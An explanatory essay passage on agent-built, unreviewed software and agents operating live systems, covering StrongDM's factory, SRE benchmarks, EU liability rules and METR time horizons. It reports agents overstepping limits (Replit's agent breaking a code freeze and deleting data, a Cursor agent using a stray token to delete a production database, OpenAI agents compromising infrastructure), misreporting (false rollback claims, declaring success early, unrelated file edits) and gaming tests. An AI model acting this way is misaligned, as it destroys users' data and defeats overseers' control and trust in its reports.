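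The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it was three months old, and saw working replicas and many simulated users. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, explains that the team gave its agents a service's public documentation and had them imitate the service's programming interface. Taylor added that they used the popular public software libraries for connecting to each service as a target, so the replica had to work with those libraries exactly as the real service did.

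According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people still stated what the software was for, shaped the scenarios and corrected the system when it went wrong. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. That is about $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate, which the gym could not afford. Willison would find the method far less interesting if it really cost that much.

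### How good the factory's software is

McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction scores, no count of faults that reached users and no comparison with code that people had reviewed. The company's later history isn't much of a test either. Delinea, an identity-security company, agreed to buy StrongDM in January 2026 (Delinea, 2026), three weeks before the account appeared, and completed the purchase in March (Ordman, 2026). In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, Willison wrote that he had heard the sale was about the core business. He also stressed that the factory was how StrongDM's AI lab worked, and not yet how the company built its core product. Customers' experience of that product therefore can't show whether the method works.

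The lab has released some of its own work. StrongDM's *Products* lists CXDB, which stores agents' conversations and results, StrongDM ID, a login system for people and agents, and Attractor, the coding agent that runs the factory. When Willison described Attractor's repository, it contained three documents that specify the program in detail for someone else's agent to build, but no code. CXDB had about 32,000 lines of code, so outsiders could read some of the code that nobody at StrongDM had reviewed.

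One of them did so for a few minutes and reported the results in *Building Attractor*, another Hacker News discussion. The commenter found errors that the program silently ignored, a single block of 800 lines, and code that searched the text of its own error messages to determine what to do next. Another reader noticed that the instructions referred to a download that apparently did not exist. A member of the StrongDM team thanked the commenter and promised to have agents work on the problems. He conceded that human experts could still generally beat the models, though by a shrinking margin.

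Another participant had a better result. They had Claude build Attractor from the 6,000 to 7,000 lines of specification, and the resulting agent worked. It then built a small weather app that was better than the ones Claude had built by itself. These accounts are all anecdotal, but scenarios can easily miss faults like the ignored errors, because the software appears to work until something goes wrong.

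A security hole in StrongDM's desktop application meant that an attacker could copy a user's login file to another computer and gain the same access. This doesn't help settle the question either, because *CVE-2026-4387* (Walker, 2026) dates the first report of the hole to May 2025, before the AI team existed.

Delinea, the new owner, has since moved towards human approval, at least for risky steps. In March 2026, it and Yubico, which makes physical security keys, announced a product for "AI Software Factories". Yubico (2026) says an agent can't put software into production until a person authorises the step with a key. This doesn't bring back code review, but it shows the companies expect customers to want a person in charge of at least that decision.

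### When everything shares one mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology writes StrongDM's code and decides whether it works. A human tester is useful partly because she makes different assumptions from the programmer. If the AI that writes the code and the AI that judges it have the same blind spots, running more scenarios will not reveal them.

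The replicas can make this worse. Suppose that, according to the payment company's manual, suspending a subscription stops all charges, but the company actually still collects any invoice it created before the suspension. One agent uses the manual to build the gym's pause button, and a second uses it to build the replica, which therefore stops all charges. The judge watches a simulated member pause, sees no charge and approves. The software could score 100% over thousands of runs and then charge real members who had paused.

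A commenter on frontpage made the same complaint about StrongDM, that replicas can contain errors too, so using them only moves the problem back a layer. The commenter added that scenario testing is a poor way to find security holes, because a tester won't look for a way to break into the database unless someone who understands the code suggests it. Scenarios describe what users want to do, so they don't cover what an attacker would try.

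Keeping the scenarios hidden from the agent works well against cheating. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed failures that the visible ones had missed, and an agent can't rewrite tests it has no access to. But a scenario based on the wrong manual is still wrong when it is hidden. The protection also weakens with use, because an agent that is repeatedly told which runs failed can gradually fit its code to the scenarios without seeing them. A team could slow this by reserving some scenarios for a final check and never giving the agent their results.

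Using a different model as the judge should help to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have stopped some bugs that good engineers had missed, so people and models evidently miss different things. Two models probably differ less, because they may have learned from much of the same text. At the gym, any model that relied only on the manual would probably believe it.

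To find errors in the manual, the gym's agents could send the same requests to the replica and to the payment company's own test account, and investigate every difference. Taylor's use of public libraries partly does this, because programmers wrote those libraries to work with the real services. It probably checks the format of requests and replies better than it checks rare behaviour, such as an old invoice remaining after a suspension. A former StrongDM customer in the same discussion doubted that anyone could keep such replicas accurate for long, because the real services keep changing.

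Agents can also learn from what happens in production. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* argues that most software factories separate deciding what to build from building it, which deprives agents of the logs, complaints and usage data that engineers rely on. At PostHog, fixes are the most common kind of change, at 40% of the total. The argument is sound within limits, though the company has an interest in the conclusion because it sells tools that collect this sort of data. Real users do not share the agents' assumptions, but they reveal a mistake only after it has affected them. Some mistakes also produce no complaints; a member who gets too large a refund, for example, may never mention it.

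### What a proof can establish

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those that tests don't try. In formal verification, someone states in an exact language what a program must do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program does it. A proof checker, such as Lean, then confirms that every step follows from fixed rules. The result is equally reliable whoever wrote the proof, even if it was a model with an incentive to cheat.

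For the gym's refunds, the requirement might be that for every fee, every day and every length of month:

refund = fee × (days in month − day) / days in month

This gives $30 for the 15th, $4 for the 28th and $56 for the 2nd. No proof could show that `return fee / 2` meets the requirement, because it gives the wrong answer on nearly every date. Requiring a proof therefore prevents the kind of cheating that defeats ordinary tests, provided the agent can't change the requirement. It also deals with part of the blind-spot problem, since the checker applies rules of logic and does not rely on a model's opinion.

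But the proof shows only that the program conforms to the specification, and the specification can be wrong. Say a member joins on the 10th of a 30-day month and pays $42 for the remaining 21 days. She pauses at the end of the 20th, with ten days left. The formula in the specification gives her $42 × 10/30, or $14. She paid $2 a day, so she should get $20. The program gives her $6 too little because whoever wrote the formula assumed that everyone pays for a whole month.

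A proof also has to start from assumptions about everything outside the program. If it relies on the payment company's manual, which wrongly says that a suspended subscription is never charged, it will contain the same error. It can show that the gym's software sends the right request, but not that the payment company will respond as expected.

Programmers in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about how useful proofs would still be. One suspected that people underuse formal languages mainly because writing in them was tedious, which matters much less if agents do it. Another gave the familiar answer that the hard part is stating the requirements. Both seem right. Proofs are a promising way to check the most important rules when people can state them exactly, such as "never charge a paused member", but they are much less useful for deciding whether the booking page is easy to understand.

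The gym's owner could not read the formula but could check examples of its results. An agent might list a dozen members with different dates and what each would get back. If the list included the member who joined on the 10th, the owner might well notice that $14 was too little. This check would require no knowledge of software, but it would depend on the agent including a case that exposed the error.

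### Code that nobody knows

In July 2025, the month StrongDM set up its team, HumanLayer, which made tools for engineers working with coding agents, also tried letting agents write code that nobody read. AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy* reports that when the automation met a problem it could not solve, Horthy, the founder, had to investigate a codebase he had stopped keeping up with. He gave up the attempt and brought code review back.

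Horthy's main argument is that tests can miss design problems. A change can pass a test showing that it fixes a bug but also tie two parts of the program together, so that months later a change to one breaks the other. He thinks this delay also makes it hard to train models to write maintainable code. In August 2026 he still doubted that automatic rules and AI reviewers could replace engineers who read the code.

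The two experiences are hard to compare. HumanLayer made its attempt with models from before the turning point of late 2025. Its products also helped people review agents' work, so Horthy had a commercial reason to think review important. StrongDM has not shown how its code holds up over several years. PostHog reports that only a few companies have publicly described working entirely without human readers. At PostHog itself, agents write about 70% of pull requests, and people at least skim 80% or more of those.

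Horthy now favours something in between. For a large change, engineers agree on the behaviour and the main structure before the agent starts, then review the design down to how the parts call one another. Small changes, such as changing the colour of a button, can go straight to the agent. This saves a lot of reading while keeping somebody familiar with the program.

The gym's owner could discuss how the software behaves but not how its code is structured. If the agents met a problem they could not solve, the owner would have to hire a programmer who had never seen the code. While members waited for their refunds, the programmer could ask an agent to explain the code, but would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

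## Releasing and running software without a person at the controls

An agent that breaks a test copy of the gym's software can throw the copy away and start again. Some mistakes in production can't be undone. The gym can refund a member it charged twice, but the refund won't cancel the fee her bank added when the second payment overdrew her account. If an agent deletes a record that has no backup, no later command will bring it back. Mistakes in production also reach users immediately. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google runs its services, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that an AI agent's mistakes can spread further and faster than a human operator's.

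An agent also has worse evidence in production than in testing. A test passes or fails, but a live service produces a stream of measurements, many of which look odd for harmless reasons. Some facts are unavailable when the agent needs them. If the payment company doesn't answer a request to charge a card, the gym's software can't determine whether the charge went through.

### One release and one failure

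Suppose the gym has 400 members, and on 25 August agents release the pause button along with new billing code that skips paused members. The old code put a unique label on each charge, so if it sent the same charge twice, the payment company recognised the repeat and ignored it. The new code mistakenly makes a new label for every attempt, so a repeat looks like a separate charge. It passed its tests because the test version of the payment service always answers the first time, so the code never had to retry.

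| Point | What happens | What the agent must be allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, 25 August | The agent adds pause dates to the member records and gives 20 members the new version. Nothing goes wrong for three days, so it gives everyone the new version. | Change the structure of the live database; choose who gets which version |
| Alert, 1 September, 6:04 | The payment company is slow to answer, and the billing run keeps retrying. A monitor reports that charges are taking far too long. | Receive alerts |
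| Diagnosis | The agent finds two payments each from 37 members. | Read the logs, the code and members' payment records |
| Repair | The agent stops the billing run, corrects the labels, refunds the 37 members and charges those the run had not reached. | Switch off part of the service; change live code; move members' money |
| Rollback | If the correction fails, the agent restores the old version. | Switch versions; decide what happens to pauses made since 25 August |

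The trial with 20 members could not have caught this fault, because nobody pays until the first of the month. Testing with a replica of the payment service that sometimes failed to respond would have caught it.

Stopping the billing run and issuing a refund each take one command, but their risks are very different. If the agent stops the run, the worst likely result is that some members pay a day late. Refunds are riskier because the payment company's records may be out of date. If the company is already cancelling the duplicate charges itself, 37 members will get their money back twice. An owner could sensibly let an agent stop the run long before letting it issue refunds.

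Rolling back to the old version can do harm, even though that version worked before. It doesn't recognise pauses, so it would charge everyone who had paused since 25 August. An agent can roll back safely only if whoever designed the release made sure the old code could handle the new data, or if the agent keeps billing switched off in the meantime.

### How well agents repair live systems

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the job of keeping a live service working. Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents on it by breaking a realistic system and asking them to fix it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 failures one at a time, with and without unrelated background disturbances. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 12 jobs, such as recovering a damaged database or setting up a storage system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) causes about 60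 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) breaks an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service in 20 different ways.

| Benchmark | Best agent | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, May | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of failures |
| Gao and colleagues, August | Claude Code with Fable 5 | Perfect on 77.8% of attempts |
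| Tian and colleagues, September | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 points out of 100 |
| Fu and colleagues, October | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded on 64.3% of attempts |

Incident-Arena has the strictest definition of a repair. The service has to perform normally under continuing traffic for three minutes after the agent stops, the repair has to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its permitted area. Across 3,000 attempts, the median time for agents to find a correct first action was 3.3 minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 55% of attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed.

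In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early. It had fixed the cause, but a backlog or a set of damaged records still kept the service from working properly. At the gym, such an agent would correct the labels and report success without refunding the 37 members. In nearly all the other failures, the agent failed a safety check, often by making a further change that spoiled a correct repair. Across eight models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost more than doubled.

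InfraBench also found that agents left work unfinished. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The last figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. One of the two tasks recreated a real incident at a university computing centre. Agents often restored access to the data, but in 53 of 54 attempts they left a marker in place showing the incident was still open.

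Agents also tend to settle on the first plausible explanation. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional errors, every agent blamed the application, and none proposed checking the disk. At the gym, that explanation would be that the payment company was slow, which is true but doesn't explain the double charges. Claude Code handled 60.8% of the problems from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those involving new kinds of failure. The size of that drop is very uncertain, because there were only 13 new problems and the score on them rose to 48.7% when the researchers added background disturbances, which should have made them harder.

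Depending on the agent, 22% to 62% of misdiagnosed failures still ended with a working system, either because a familiar remedy happened to work or because the agent kept trying. The repair helps users at the time, but the agent may leave behind a false account of what went wrong. In the playbook's loop from incident to new intent, the next change would start from that account.

SRE-Marathon's results look the worst, but they also need the most allowance for test conditions. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, the agents ran only once every two minutes, and the two models tested, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not the strongest available. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The methods earned most of their points by grouping alerts and locating causes. A program that followed fixed rules and used no language model came second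 with 33.5 points.

More worryingly, some agents did harm. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had done anything. The same four methods improved the service when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent is better than no agent, and would have to test the particular combination of model and harness.

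### Comparison with coding

Whether agents are worse at operations than at coding depends on the coding test. GPT-5.4 diagnosed and repaired 53.3% of the failures in SREGym without background disturbances. It scored 25% on SWE-EVO, which tests whole releases, while the slightly older GPT-5.2 scored 73% on single bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Repairing a live failure thus seems to be harder than fixing one reported bug and easier than producing a release, although these tests weren't designed to be compared with each other.

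Scores for diagnosis alone are rising but still moderate. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, agents receive recorded evidence from a failure and must identify the components that contributed to it. They score higher for finding all of them without blaming others. The best score was 47% in May, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 56.2% by late November. People may do far better on some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

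The same score also means less in operations than in coding, where an agent can try three times and the team can keep the version that passes the tests. On InfraBench, Fable 5 got a perfect result on 10 of the 12 tasks in at least one of three attempts, but each attempt started with a fresh copy of the system. On a live database, the second attempt starts from whatever state the first one left.

### Acting on the wrong thing

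Most of the benchmarks above give the agent a specific problem to solve, but much operational work starts with a vaguer request, such as "delete the old backup" when there are three old backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such requests. It used 69 tasks based on real incidents and tool behaviour, with 32 versions of the instruction for each task. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do.

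When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. How precisely the target was described mattered most. The share of actions that were right and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the target was named precisely to 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Agents sometimes asked which object the user meant, and asked more often as the target became less clear.

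Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would hit a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%), whereas a careful engineer slows down before touching production. The agents were small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran with confirmation switched off, so these rates probably overstate how often the best current agents would overstep.

Agents also overstep when requests are clear. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks, often while appearing to have finished the job. A test that checks only the requested result would miss these changes.

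### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, which lets people build and host applications by describing them. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent altered the live system and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. When he asked, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission.

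The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still change the production database. Lemkin wrote that the agent also told him a rollback would not work, but that it worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing anything. Both remedies limit what the agent can do even if it misunderstands its instructions.

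The second case, in late April 2026, involved PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 in a test environment when the agent found login details that didn't match. According to Gizmochina, it searched the code without asking for help, found an access token in another file, and used it to delete a storage volume belonging to the production database. The token had been made for an unrelated job, managing web domains, and the deletion required no confirmation, according to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*.

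An AI coding agent deleted a company's database and the volume's backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours and months of customer data were lost, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The final loss may have been smaller. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the hosting company, Railway, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that a full reconstruction would probably take weeks.

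Accounts of the cause differ. PocketOS called the failure systemic. Computing emphasises that Railway let one command wipe the backups as well. Ji and colleagues treat the case as an example of an unclear instruction, because nothing in it confined the agent to the test environment. This explanation seems the weakest, since Crane could hardly have listed every system the agent should leave alone. A token that worked only for web domains would have stopped the deletion however the agent interpreted its task, and backups stored elsewhere would have reduced the loss to a minor disruption.

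Both agents produced something like a confession, and the press quoted these statements widely. They are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked why it broke a rule will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command.

AI laboratories face the same risk on their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions.

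### A ladder of authority

Between no access and full control, a company can give an agent authority in steps.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | The login cannot change anything | Every repair waits for a person to work it out and do it |
| Propose | The agent's diagnoses match the ones engineers later confirmed | Minutes if someone is on call, hours if everyone is asleep |
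| Act on a test copy | Tools and logins that cannot reach production; results on the copy that match results in production | Time to run the copy, plus a person's approval to release |
| Release to a few users, with automatic rollback | A long run of releases without serious harm, and rehearsed rollbacks that include the data | Days or weeks, until any fault has had time to appear |
| Act freely | A record that covers unfamiliar failures, and hard limits on the damage one action can do | None, until something goes wrong |

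Even the first step needs care, because inspecting a system can change it. On one InfraBench task, the only copy of some lost data was in a temporary log, and opening the database could erase that log. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations tested destroyed evidence at least once through careless diagnosis of this kind. An agent with read-only access should therefore work from a copy of any data that inspection might change.

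The second step relies on a person who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. The requests may nearly always be sensible, or people may stop reading them. To find out, a company could occasionally insert a request that should be refused and see who refuses it. The gym's owner would probably approve everything, so this step would add delay without much safety. The owner can still judge requests about the business, such as "refund these 37 members $60 each".

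Google has a similar scale, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the system handles a whole incident, including unfamiliar ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues regard the step from 2 to 3 as critical, because at level 3 the agent acts without a person's approval, though only in specific, well-understood situations. Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents, and a proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified one exactly, including the program and version to restore. Experts check a varied sample of the incidents so that errors in the automatically generated answers don't inflate the agent's score.

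This suggests granting an agent authority separately for each kind of action. The gym's agent might be free to stop the billing run at any hour but still need a person to approve any refund it proposes.

Google also builds limits into the tools. An agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and receives only the permissions a task needs, when it needs them. Every tool must be able to predict an action's effects without carrying it out. The tools refuse dangerous requests whoever makes them. To take a group of servers out of use, for example, an agent has to go through a program that first checks whether the others can carry the load. The system assesses the risk each time, because an action that is safe when traffic is low can be dangerous when it is high. Under rules like these, the token that PocketOS's agent found in a file would have been useless to it. But the paper describes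 Google's approach more than its results, and few companies could build all this themselves.

The higher steps need a surprising amount of evidence. If an agent has made 300 releases without causing serious harm, its owner can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious harm is below 1%. An agent with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of making 300 releases without serious harm (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At one release a week, the gym would need almost six years to collect that record, and it might have to start again with a new model, which could behave differently.

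Releasing to a few users first also reveals less when the service is small. If a fault affects one member in 50, a trial with 20 members has only a 33% chance of including anyone affected (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). A service with a million users could try the same release on 1% of them, and the fault would almost certainly appear. The gym would do better to rent its software from a company that runs the same system for thousands of gyms. That company could reach 300 releases in a few days, though releasing the same change to a thousand gyms would not count as a thousand independent tests.

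Waiting for a person lets a fault do more damage, which is a reason to give agents more authority. A faulty billing run, for example, keeps charging people twice while its owner sleeps. Google allows its alert agents only about two minutes to gather background information before an engineer gets the alert, because any delay prolongs the damage. The best candidates for early autonomy are actions that stop harm quickly and are easy to undo. Few of the benchmarks measure these actions separately, since they mostly score complete repairs.

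### Who answers for released software

When an engineer approves a release, the company knows whom to ask about it. Stanford Law School argues that if nobody reviewed the code, it is unclear whether the people who designed the process, the model provider or the company selling the product should be liable for a failure. Customers who learn how the software was made have no standard for judging it. The contracts still contain the disclaimers that software companies used when people wrote and read every line.

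Two new European Union laws partly settle this, and both make the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer is generally whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. A gym in the EU that gave its members an app with the gym's name on it could therefore be a manufacturer, even if its owner had never seen the code.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected devices and software. It would probably cover the gym's phone app but not a booking website on its own. Under the Act's timetable, only its reporting duties apply to manufacturers in December 2026. Since 11 September, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a security hole in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, has had 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The main duties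 begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, test the product regularly, document it, and fix security holes throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

None of these duties requires a person to approve each change. The closest the Act comes is having someone sign a declaration, on the manufacturer's behalf, that the product meets the requirements. An update that substantially alters the product's purpose or security can trigger a new assessment, which the Act doesn't require a person to carry out. The 24-hour deadline is the more practical difficulty for a service that runs unattended. If an agent notices an attack on Saturday morning and the owner reads its message on Monday, the owner may already have missed the deadline. It would be prudent to have the agent wake someone, or to authorise it to send the warning itself.

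The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Until then, the older liability rules apply. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. If a defect injures someone, or damages private property or private data, the manufacturer must pay compensation whether or not it was careless. This includes defects introduced later by an update under the manufacturer's control. A contract cannot exclude this liability, so the disclaimers that Stanford Law School criticizes would not work against an injured person.

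The directive doesn't require human approval either, and approval would not be much of a defence. Because liability doesn't depend on carelessness, a manufacturer can't escape it by showing that a competent engineer read the code. Good records matter more, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. A company that let agents release software without logging what they did would risk that presumption.

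Many of the losses in this section fall outside the directive, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial loss. The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS could not claim under it, and neither could the 37 gym members who paid twice. Both groups would depend on their contracts and on payment rules, as they would if a person had made the mistake.

The gym's owner could try to pass the risk on by insuring against it or by renting the software from a company that promises to cover any losses. Stanford Law School points out that insurers price risks by categories they already understand, and that their models don't yet have a category for software that no person has reviewed.

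## Measuring how much agents finish without help

An insurer pricing coverage for such software would need to know how often agents finish a job correctly without help. That rate depends heavily on the length of the job.

### How small failures combine

Suppose adding the pause button takes ten steps, from asking the owner about refunds to confirming that the payment company doesn't charge the first paused member. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To get all ten right 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means failing once in 1,000 steps instead of once in 20.

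Adding a check after each step is usually easier than making the agent that reliable:

| Arrangement | Failures left at each step | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | 60% |
| A check that catches and repairs 90% of failures | 0.5% | 95% |
| The same check, blind to half the kinds of failure | 2.75% | 76% |

In the last row, the check misses all of the failures it can't detect (2.5% of steps) and a tenth of the others (0.25%). Catching every failure it can detect would raise the total only from 76% to 78%. Adding a second check that misses different failures, such as using the payment company's own test account alongside the replica, would raise it much more.

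These figures assume that failing at one step doesn't change the chance of failing at another. Real failures often cluster. An agent that misunderstands the refund rule will probably get the code, the tests and the email to members wrong as well. With a 95% success rate at each step, the success rate for the whole job could be anywhere from 50%, if no job had more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures fell on the same 5% of jobs.

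Clustering raises the total but makes retries less useful. An agent that failed by bad luck will probably succeed on a retry, but one that relied on a wrong manual will make the same mistake again. The figures for checks also assume that a check catches this agent's typical mistakes at least as well as it catches others, which is doubtful if the same model does the work and checks it. Measuring whole jobs is therefore safer than multiplying the success rates of their parts.

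### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the size of a job by how long it takes a person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. People with the relevant expertise do a set of tasks in software and AI research, and METR records their times.
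2. An agent attempts each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it passes through 80%, and is always shorter.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

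where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not the time the agent spends working. An agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail at it in ten.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

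The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. In January its collection had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate its limit.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These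 figures fit the earlier estimate reasonably well, since about seven months, or roughly two doublings, passed between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and doubling 12 hours twice gives 48.

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could plausibly make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it averages their times. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks would then be rated as longer.

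Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks does not explain recent progress.

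### Why half the time is not enough

An agent with a 50% horizon of a work week fails half the time at week-long tasks. The gym's owner would want a much lower failure rate before leaving it alone with the billing code, and could then trust it only with much shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on b. The table uses the formula above with a horizon of 40 hours and two illustrative values of b:

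| Required success rate | Longest task if b = 1 | Longest task if b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

The bottom rows are extrapolations, because testing a 99% success rate directly would take hundreds of attempts at tasks that are graded without error. The curve was fitted mainly to the middle of the range and may be wrong at the ends. Still, an agent that can often complete a week-long task may be reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes.

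A 50% success rate is very useful when someone checks the results. Suppose a task would take an engineer t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes v hours. If the agent fails, the engineer does the task by hand. The engineer spends v + (1 − p)t hours on average, which is less than t whenever v is less than p × t. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, delegating it saves time if checking takes under 20 hours. This explains how agents can take over so much of the work at AI companies while still failing often.

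Without a checker, the harm from a failure matters more than the time saved. METR's tasks don't measure that harm, because nothing outside the test depends on the result. An agent that leaves a test program unfinished and one that deletes its database both count as failures. Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The horizon is therefore a better guide to whether an agent can build a refund calculator than to whether it can decide what the gym should refund.

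### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI's two reports on its own research cover real work, where instructions are less tidy than in a benchmark. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Between 1 August and 18 October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves models, according to EconoTimes.

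These tasks are much shorter than a work week. Fitting a METR-style curve to October's two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is fitted to only two points and the 15-minute horizon lies far outside their range, but the gap from METR's benchmark is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

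Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If his figure for OpenAI is about 15 minutes, the benchmark-based horizon is eight or nine hours. He converted scores on other benchmarks into METR's units, so the ratios depend on that conversion as well as on the companies' data.

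Naam is right that nobody should read benchmark horizons as the length of job an agent can do at work, but the ratios probably exaggerate how much worse agents do at work. A researcher may step in because it is quicker than waiting, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. OpenAI's measure then doesn't count the task as unaided, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Nobody steps in on a METR task, so the agent has a chance to recover from a bad start.

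OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed an intervention, but this finding is also hard to interpret. A researcher might have supplied a missing file name, which the gym's owner could have done, or spotted that the whole experiment was pointless, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Which tasks get counted

Researchers choose what to delegate, and they presumably avoid tasks they expect an agent to get wrong. The success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be across all of their work.

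The choice also affects the trend. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, with the success rates above. If monitoring rose from 0% to 39% of the delegated work, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents did not improve. A change in delegation alone could therefore produce a rise as large as the one OpenAI reported, although the real mix of work is much broader and better models very likely contributed.

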